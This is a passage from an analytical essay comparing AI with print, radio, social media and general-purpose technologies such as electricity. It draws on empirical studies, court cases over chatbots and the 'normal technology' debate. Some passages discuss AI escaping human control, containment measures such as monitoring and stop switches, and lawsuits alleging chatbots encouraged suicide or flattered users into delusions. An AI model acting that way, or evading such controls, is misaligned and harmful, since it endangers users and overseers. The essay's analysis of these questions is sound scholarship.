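With unrounded figures, the estimate is 0.58, or 78 percentage points of extra growth. When Dittmar repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect, as one would expect if Mainz mattered because of printing. But the 0.58 estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to twice the estimated effect.

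The effect also varied greatly from place to place. In a smaller set of cities with complete records, ports with presses did far better than ports without them, but Dittmar could not clearly distinguish the gains in inland cities from chance. He attributes this difference to the hundreds of manuals printers published to teach merchants to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts, skills that were most valuable in ports. Only 16 of the ports in this set had an early press, so the result depends heavily on a few cities.

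Migration could explain why Dittmar found faster growth in cities with presses even though the national effect is missing. Early modern cities had more deaths than births and grew by attracting migrants, so some of that faster growth may have been people moving from elsewhere. Dittmar assumes that a press in one city didn't slow growth in other places, and he reports evidence for this. If he is wrong, Europe as a whole gained less than the cities with presses did.

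In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), Jared Rubin also used distance from Mainz to study religion. A press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. This supports Eisenstein's view that print mattered for the Reformation, and it helps to explain some of the slow growth in Dittmar's data. Cities with presses grew more slowly in the Netherlands during the sixteenth century, and in Germany they fell behind over the longer run. Catholic and Protestant armies fought over both regions, and parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30% of their people during the Thirty Years War (1618–1648). Dittmar does not treat these wars as unrelated to printing, because the press had helped to spread the divisions behind them. The religious conflict may have offset some of printing's economic benefit.

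### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Interwar Germany offers a direct test of McLuhan's claim, because the political content of its radio changed twice while the technology stayed much the same. Before 1929, stations broadcast mainly music, culture and education. The Weimar government then added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared how votes changed in places with stronger and weaker reception.

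Radio reduced the Nazi vote while Germany's Weimar government controlled it. Without radio, the party would have won an estimated 22.3% in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, radio raised the party's share by an estimated 2.9 points, to 43.9%. That was about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and breaking up opponents' meetings during those weeks, so radio was one cause among several.

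Listeners' existing views also mattered. Later broadcasts against Jews increased denunciations and deportations most in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by pogroms at the time of the Black Death. The broadcasts reduced them in places where antisemitism had historically been low. McLuhan could reply that the study compared places within a country that already had radio, so it can't show how radio itself had changed Germany. But anyone who wanted to know in 1930 whether radio would help or harm democracy needed to ask who would run the stations.

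The worst outcome that researchers have tried to attribute to a broadcaster is the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which Hutu extremists organised the murder of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, founded by Hutu hardliners, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the authorities would not punish killers. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the station's effect from differences in radio reception, since Rwanda's hills can block a signal from one village but not from another nearby. He calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with how many people local courts later prosecuted, allowing for altitude, distance from the transmitter and differences between districts.

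Villages with better reception of RTLM had more killers. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed the participation of about 51,000 of the 509,000 people prosecuted, or 10%, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not broadcast calls for genocide, had no such effect, so content mattered here too. The broadcasts also affected people who couldn't hear them. Of the roughly 22,000 militia members whose participation he attributed to RTLM, about 16,000 joined because of reception in neighbouring villages, perhaps because listeners from those villages came to recruit them. A study of listeners alone would have missed most of the effect on the militias.

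In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. About a third of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's calculation only a fifth of the population had reception. People in the region gathered to hear the news and carried radios to the fields, which in Rwanda often lay on slopes where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told everyone what he had heard. When Danning removed reception from the statistical model, it predicted prosecutions in new data just as well. Interviews with perpetrators also suggest that most joined because someone recruited them in person, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

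These points cast doubt on the 10% figure more than they show that radio had no effect. Random mistakes about who was listening usually make an effect look smaller than it is. A real but modest cause may also add little to a model's predictions when other causes are much stronger. Danning cites an analysis of larger districts that found no relation between reception and killing, but this comparison is misleading because reception was better in the north and violence was worse in the south for other reasons. Danning accepts that most researchers think radio had some effect. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, about 90% of the participation would have occurred without RTLM.

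### Television and social media

Television has a more mixed record. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages whose reception differed because of mountains, much as Yanagizawa-Drott later did with Rwanda's hills. Where reception was better, villagers spent more time with television and radio, took part in fewer social activities and trusted others less, but village government seemed to work no worse. Danning reviews other studies of television. In Italy, early access to Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels was associated with more votes for his party later. Those channels had mostly shown entertainment and hardly mentioned politics, so this is better evidence for McLuhan than anything from German radio. In East Germany, researchers found no link between West German television and protests against the regime.

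Social media is the only one of the four that researchers have studied with large randomised experiments. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of American users leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left knew less about the news, held less polarised views and felt better.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers paid a random 27% of them to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved the combined score by 0.060 standard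 deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result might be due to chance after accounting for the many outcomes the researchers tested.

These effects are small. The average psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations. Young Americans' emotional state, measured on a different scale, worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared one use of a phone with another.

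Some critics conclude from such small effects that social media can't be responsible for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The sociologist Chris Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that this doesn't follow, because the trials test something else:

- They measure what happens when people quit, usually after years of use. A teenager who has learned to compare herself constantly with others may keep the habit after closing her account.
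- They last weeks, while the worry is about years of exposure.
- They remove one person while that person's friends stay online. The worry is about what happens when nearly all teenagers join.

Felton thinks the third difference may be the most important. A teenager who quits social media on her own may lose touch with friends who make their plans online. She still hears what circulates there, her friends' distress can still affect her, and her school may have reorganised itself around the apps. Her happiness after three weeks is therefore a poor guide to how happy she would be if nobody had ever joined. This is a statistical version of Postman's red dye argument. It explains how the small measured effects could coexist with a large effect on everyone, but it doesn't show that there is one. Allcott and colleagues also warn that the results could differ if many users left at once.

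Felton's remedy is to compare whole groups, such as schools that adopt a medium and schools that do not. Facebook's opening to American colleges, one after another in 2004 and 2005, came close to such a comparison. A 2022 study cited by Allcott and colleagues found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook arrived. Facebook had no news feed at first, so its effects then may differ from those of today's platforms. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, combine experiments of this kind with surveys, company documents and other evidence, and conclude that the harm is large enough to affect whole populations. Researchers still disagree about this more than twenty years after Facebook began.

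### What the record predicts

The best-supported pattern is that institutions adjust slowly. Printing was about 260 years old when Britain passed its first copyright law in 1710, and researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, let alone how to remedy it. Harm can occur before institutions adjust. Luther published his criticisms nearly seventy years after Gutenberg's first press, but the Nazis affected an election within weeks of gaining control of German radio, and RTLM had been on the air for nine months when the Rwandan genocide began. The radio cases were faster partly because millions of people already had access to radio. A new use of an established medium can therefore spread much faster than the medium itself did.

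Large effects that hardly anyone foresaw are also common. Some of the first things Gutenberg's press printed were indulgences, certificates the Church sold that offered relief from punishment for sin. Printing gave the Church a convenient way to make more of them, but two generations later Luther used it to attack their sale. If the comparison with AI holds, confident lists of AI's social effects deserve little trust, including the reassuring ones.

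The record of mass violence is harder to use for forecasting. Researchers studied radio in Rwanda because a genocide had happened there, but nearly every other country had radio and no genocide. Danning cites a study that found less collective violence in African countries where more people owned radios. Mobile phone coverage was associated with more violence in Africa but fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq. A new medium can make killing easier to organise where powerful people already want it, as Hutu leaders did in 1994, but these studies don't show that new media usually increase violence.

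Radio, television and social media, like print, had no way to cause human extinction. They did harm by influencing people to march, denounce their neighbours or kill, and people could refuse. Many listeners did refuse in the parts of Germany where they disliked the message. Such refusals would not limit a system that acts without persuading anyone, even if AI models are also a medium.

The media ecologists give little support to the forecast that AI will go the way of print. Innis, McLuhan, Ong and Postman thought that each medium reorganised society in its own way, so someone who understood manuscripts could not have predicted the effects of print, and someone who understood newspapers could not have predicted those of television. If they were right, the media in this reference class are alike mainly in that they surprised people. Johns's account doesn't support the forecast any better.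 He argues that print became trustworthy because particular people in particular cities spent generations making it so. Their success doesn't tell us whether anyone will do the same for the next medium.

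## Deciding whether large AI models belong with media

The history of print and radio is evidence about AI only if AI is a medium in the ways that mattered in those cases. The dispute mostly concerns large models, the systems behind chatbots, which companies train on enormous collections of text, images and video. Some researchers group these models with writing and libraries. Others think the models stopped belonging in that group once they could produce ideas that nobody gave them.

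### The case for membership

The best-known case for classing large AI models with media is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist published in *Science*. They argue that people go wrong when they ask how intelligent a large model is, as though it were a person. Humans have always depended on what other humans have learned. Speech, pictures, writing, print, film and internet search each changed how people pass that knowledge on, and large models are the latest addition.

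Every technology is cultural in a weak sense, because people teach one another to use it. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, Shalizi (2025) reserves the term *cultural technology* for one that changes how people pass on culture. Steam power transformed societies without being a cultural technology in this sense, while Farrell and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia, which is one, may have had limited effects. Calling AI a cultural technology therefore doesn't imply that its effects will be small or large.

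The argument rests on how a language model works. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to text that people actually wrote. For a passage made up of the words *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, training tries to raise the sum

log *p*(*w*₁) + log *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + log *p*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + …

where *p*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) is the probability the model gives to the third word once it has the first two. A user's prompt supplies the opening words, and the model draws the rest from its probabilities. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is thus dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whom AI companies pay to rate the model's answers. Shalizi thinks that fearing such a system will become an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

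A card catalogue only points to what is on the shelves, but a model can also rearrange that material, for example by rewriting an ornate essay in plain language. Farrell and colleagues therefore also compare models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which they call *social technologies*. These condense what many people know and want into a summary that others can act on. For example, a baker can respond to a rise in the price of wheat without knowing which harvest failed.

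Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call such a summary a *coarse-graining*, meaning a picture that keeps a few features of something complex and discards the rest. One of their examples comes from the historian William Cronon. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. But two loads of the same grade could differ in quality, and the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, learned to profit from the difference.

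Suppose, with invented figures, that the top grade allows up to 3% dirt. An elevator owner buys one load with 1% dirt at the top price and an equal load with 5% at a lower price. Mixed together, they contain 3% dirt, so he sells everything as top grade. The first farmer earns nothing extra for supplying unusually clean grain, and the second gets the low price for grain that sells at the high one. Chicago's farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked purely technical.

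A language model also discards information, and its training affects what it loses. Since training rewards a good average, a model can gain by doing slightly better on common cases and much worse on rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 examples are unusual, improving by 0.01 on each of the other 990 adds 9.9 to the total score, which outweighs the 9 points lost by doing 0.9 worse on each unusual one. Farrell and Shalizi expect people in unusual circumstances to suffer most from this, often with no sign that the model is unreliable in their case. They think the same will be true of any system close to AGI that is developed from current models. However, a bigger model can improve on both common and rare cases, so performance on rare cases may get better every year even if it still lags behind.

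If large models are social technologies, the history of bureaucracy can help forecast their effects. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial administrators by statistics such as economic growth, and the administrators learned to doctor the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect the manipulation to continue if Beijing starts relying on AI summaries, because administrators can have subordinates write the documents that the model will summarise.

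Some people in American politics expected something very different. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of the two asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

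### Imitation and innovation in children and models

The claim that large models only pass on knowledge has some experimental support, though from models that are now old. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguished imitation, which spreads existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Culture needs both, since without discovery there would be nothing worth copying. They predicted that models trained on text would be good at imitation and poor at innovation.

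To test this, Yiu and colleagues asked participants whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help here. The teapot does, because it has a round base to trace. In the imitation task, participants chose which of the same objects went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The researchers gave a series of such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five models. They gave each model every problem six times, with the options in a different order each time, because the order could change the answer.

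| Participants | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far lower on the innovation task, which suggests that the associated object was misleading it. All five models scored lower on innovation than on imitation, as the researchers had predicted. But GPT-4 came within ten points of the children on innovation, a gap that could be due to chance given the published standard errors, though its gap with the adults was too large to be. The differences between models also suggest that innovation was improving quickly, which is hard to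 reconcile with a fixed limit on what a model can learn from text.

Another set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. The name and the machine were both made up, so nobody could solve the puzzle from memory. Four-year-olds played with the blocks and worked out the rule. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models failed to find the right kind of rule.

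The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the children could choose their next experiment and the models could only read about experiments that others had done. But Yiu and colleagues regard this ability to choose as part of what separates children from language models. They also noticed that some models cited the researchers' earlier articles on blickets as the source of their answers, much as a library would.

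### Harari's objection

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is radically different from earlier technologies because it can create ideas and make decisions by itself. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, let alone a new holy book. Harari calls AI an "agent" for this reason and fears new kinds of financial crisis, AI-led religious cults and AI-managed totalitarian empires. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this view erroneous and insists that AI is a tool.

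Calling a large model a "tool" or an "agent" won't settle whether it belongs with media, but Harari's two abilities suggest a test. A medium passes on what people know but doesn't discover things or act in the world. If a large model can do either with little human help, it has an important ability that the history of print and radio doesn't cover.

Farrell and colleagues come close to accepting this test. They describe intelligent agents as able to act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise those models based on evidence. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day. But in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it, and that making large models bigger would not change what kind of thing they are.

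Harari's holy book is a weak example of discovery. A model could write one by blending existing scriptures, and nobody could check whether it contained any new truths. Yiu and colleagues point out that even a Wikipedia article is new text that none of its editors could have produced alone. Mathematics allows a much clearer test, because a proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians usually know whether anyone has proved a famous result before.

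### Applying the test

When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it cannot be passing on an existing proof. By the test of discovery, the model is then more than a medium, provided that people contributed little. The proof is much weaker evidence of this if a mathematician supplied the main ideas and the model filled in routine steps.

Outside mathematics, it's harder to tell whether a model has discovered an answer or remembered it. Yiu and colleagues give the example of a school exam, where a correct answer may show that a student understands the subject, or only that she remembers what her teacher said. One impressive conversation with a chatbot is ambiguous in the same way, so they recommend controlled tests with unfamiliar problems, such as the teapot and the blicket detector.

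Farrell and Shalizi give reasons to expect large models to miss what is new. They cite Daniel Berliner's work on software that analyses public comments on government policy. Language models are good at sorting comments into broad themes but weak at spotting the rare comment that contains information officials didn't already have. Finding such information is much of the reason for asking the public.

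They also quote a 2019 comparison by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein between officials who deal directly with the public and algorithms that do similar work. An official who meets an unfamiliar case uses it to refine their understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with great but mistaken confidence.

Both points concern noticing something unusual, which is only part of discovery. Plenty of people also overlook odd cases in paperwork, so doing so is not enough to show that a model is a kind of library. The 2019 comparison also predates today's large models, although Farrell and Shalizi think these models have the same weakness.

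When a model works on a proof, a computer can reject every false step, and the model can keep trying. These rejections correct the model with information from outside its training text, much as the blicket detector corrected the children. No such checker exists for a model deciding which of the comments it reads matters most. If this difference is important, large models will make discoveries first in fields where a machine can easily check the answer, and will look more like media elsewhere.

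### How defenders of the thesis can reply

The work of Farrell, Shalizi and their colleagues suggests several replies to the argument that a model is not a medium because it has made a discovery.

If combining old ideas into a proof that nobody had found counts as passing on knowledge, the test can't distinguish anything. Human mathematicians also build proofs from the work of others, so most of them would be media too. Defenders of the media view would face this problem if they said that a model with a new proof had only recombined existing mathematics. The 2025 article had already suggested that large models might benefit science by revealing unprecedented connections and patterns that no individual human can see.

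Another reply is that a system capable of discovery is more than a language model. Yiu and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards, comes closer to seeking the truth than predicting text does. The thesis could still be true of models trained only to predict text, but it would no longer cover models that companies also train with rewards.

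The reply that best fits their work is that social technologies have always made discoveries. Shalizi counts markets, bureaucracies, democracies and scientific disciplines as social technologies, and notes that all of them accomplish feats beyond any individual mind. In April 2025, he wrote that he had no idea what feats large models might achieve, and added, "Maybe we'll find out." On this view, producing a new proof does not make a model a person, just as discovering a vaccine does not make the field of immunology a person.

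The same reply works against Harari's point about decisions. Bureaucracies, unlike printing presses, already make decisions about people, such as whether to refuse someone a pension. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell presents markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that constantly calculate and can crush people without any intent behind it. Large models would be a new member of this old family of monsters. He rejects both the forecast that superhuman AI may soon discard humanity and the view of AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, because he thinks neither captures how strange the consequences will be.

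This reply preserves the thesis but changes the reference class. Someone who finds the comparison with print reassuring is relying on a record in which the machine only copied and people decided what to do with the copies. The record of social technologies is worse. Farrell and Shalizi report that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. They use the case to warn against officials relying on a summary that hides inconvenient facts.

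Even social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies may lack a feature that matters for AI, the ability to act with less human involvement. A bureaucracy acts through its staff, who can leak, stall or refuse, just as some German listeners in the 1930s refused to be persuaded. Companies now sell software that depends less on people, such as Dots, a system of autonomous agents that OpenAI began rolling out in ChatGPT in October 2026. The history of social technologies is a good guide to how people will fight over AI systems and use them against one another, which is what Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on. But it's a poor guide to what happens if the systems pursue something nobody intended, because markets and bureaucracies have always needed people to run them.

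Whether large models belong with media can therefore depend on the question. A chatbot that summarises the news does much the same job as a newspaper, so the history of media is relevant to whether its readers will be better informed. Media is not the right comparison for the danger that AI systems escape human control, because that danger depends on what the systems do when nobody is reading their output.

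### Speech or product?

American courts face a version of this dispute with money at stake. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and others in a federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life.

The company defended itself by treating its chatbot as a form of media. In a court filing that George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces, it compared the case to earlier suits over music, films, television and video games, which courts had dismissed because the US First Amendment protects speech. It also argued that product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, does not cover services or intangible ideas.

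A ruling that chatbot output is protected speech would probably defeat most such claims, including those for negligence. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* explains that the families would then have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. It also takes the position that the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. She left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, writing that at that early stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) made the ruling sound more final than it was. Conway also found that the company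 could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The free-speech group FIRE's summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises her treatment of the First Amendment as cursory.

Conway's distinction between design and content doesn't match the distinction between a medium and an agent. A television set that catches fire is a defective product even though the programmes on it are speech. A court could also protect a chatbot's answers because people have a right to read them, without deciding whether the answers came from the people who wrote the training text, the company or the model. Legal rulings are therefore weak evidence about which reference class AI belongs in, though they will affect how companies build it.

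*Garcia* ended without resolving the issue. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, settled with several other families at about the same time. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

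The argument has since moved to cases against OpenAI. In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve suits be coordinated which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs rely on product liability and object to the chatbot's "sycophantic design". In another case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit.

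Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of their accusations echo the claims that states had settled two months earlier with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In these suits, at least, state lawyers are treating a chatbot company much as they treated a social media company.

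## Comparing AI with electricity and the internet

Economists often class AI with *general-purpose technologies* such as steam power, electricity, computers and the internet, which people use across most of the economy. This class is wider than media, and someone who chooses it doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is more like a book or an author. They expect AI to change most kinds of work, but over decades, because the earlier technologies took that long.

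The best-known case for this comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages:

1. *Invention*. Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation*. Companies turn the method into products that people can use.
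3. *Adoption*. A person or a firm decides to use one of these products.
4. *Diffusion*. Use spreads through society, and firms, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

A breakthrough in the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the others. The last stage is usually the slowest, because people have to reorganise their work before they get most of the benefit.

### Why electricity took forty years

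Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly forty years electricity did little for the measured productivity of American factories. The economic historian Paul David thought this delay could explain why productivity grew slowly while computers were spreading in the 1980s, and his *Computer and Dynamo* explicitly compared the computer to the dynamo, an electric generator. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) later explained what had held the factories back.

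A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, owners who switched to electricity kept much of this arrangement. They installed several motors, each turning a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines. This *group drive* used little of electricity's potential, but the old buildings and equipment still worked, so replacing them was rarely worth the cost.

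The larger gains came from *unit drive*, which gives each machine its own motor. Owners no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Changes outside the factory mattered too. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because the utilities were by then largely free of regulation by individual towns and could build bigger networks. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. High schools were also producing more graduates who could learn new routines quickly.

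Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used grew by more than 5% a year, after growing by less than 1% a year for about thirty years. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David and Wright warned against using this history as a timetable. British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had caught up by the end of the 1930s, because they could copy a system that others had already worked out. Part of the forty-year delay was therefore the time it took to work out that system. David and Wright also thought that a close match between the early spread of computers and of electricity could be a coincidence. The history of electricity shows that it can be too early to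 give up on a technology that has not yet raised productivity, but not whether or when that technology will raise it.

David and Wright also had doubts about the class itself. Other economists had defined a general-purpose technology as one with much room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong links to other technologies. The resulting list ran from the waterwheel to the laser and even included the factory system. David and Wright suspected that history was too short for so many separate revolutions. A forecaster faces Venn's trade-off here, because a short list of steam, electricity and computers has too few members for a reliable base rate, while a long one includes things that have little in common with AI.

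### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things by calling AI "normal". They describe present-day AI as a tool and not a humanlike mind. They predict that AI will transform the economy gradually, over decades, with people still in control. Finally, they recommend that governments treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies, and avoid drastic measures designed for a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human. Someone can accept the description but reject the prediction, since future AI may be more than a tool.

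Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion partly because mistakes can have serious consequences. They had collected about 50 examples of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways that their developers don't notice. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it could flag cases that the doctor had already recognised.

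Another limit is how fast an AI system can learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much useful work resembles driving more than chess. Firms also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each firm.

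Their argument about danger depends on distinguishing *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change its environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think a capable system becomes dangerous only if people let it acquire power, and that people can prevent this with methods engineers already use. For example, a company can give a system access only to the files it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install a switch to stop it if something goes wrong. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep it from gaining power, so they focus on making sure it would use that power well.

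Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most important tasks. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They describe all this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities, partly because they think estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis.

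Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant, so Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to correct this. They expect AI's social effects to be large and hard to predict, like those of cars and social media. Hardly anyone foresaw that chatbots that flatter their users would be blamed for reinforcing delusions. Calling AI "normal" also doesn't mean that it will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their original essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, because they had argued that AI's effects would be slow even if progress was fast.

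The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first included "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

### The case for a faster and stranger change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research and soon produce superintelligence. The group replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expected that within two to ten years AI would begin *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Slow adoption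 in hospitals and factories would then matter much less, because the most important changes would happen inside AI companies before most other firms had adapted.

Past delays are a weak guide to this possibility. A factory owner in 1900 had to build a new plant to get the most out of electricity, but an AI company can use its latest model as soon as training ends. It also employs people who are unusually good at using the model and faces little regulation of its internal research. The AI Futures Project also expects politicians, their staff and the armed forces to use AI early. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so their essay is little help with one of the three groups whose decisions the AI Futures Project considers most important.

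The two sides also disagree about whose behaviour determines the speed of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are mostly cautious institutions, while the AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users matter most. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff to use sepsis tools, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. "Clinical decisions" could cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment, so neither number shows how much doctors depend on AI.

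The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because they needed far more practice than a person does. Future systems may need less, which is a good reason not to treat twenty years as a fixed limit. But they would still need some real-world experience, and some experiments, such as drug trials, take a long time however clever the experimenter is.

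Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project replies that a sufficiently capable system could help remove those obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

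A further objection, from 2026, is that gradual impact does not show that AI belongs with electricity. Hospitals and courts are slow to adopt almost anything, so their slow adoption of AI is evidence about those institutions rather than about AI. Earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools but left the thinking to them, whereas AI can increasingly do the thinking too. If AI eventually replaced human judgement in most decisions, the change would be unlike electrification even if it took fifty years.

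Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection in the guide, where they wrote that they were only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The objection doesn't undermine that recommendation, but the recommendation isn't evidence about what will happen. The speed of change still matters for risk, because slow change gives people more time to notice harm and respond, as long as they are still able to.

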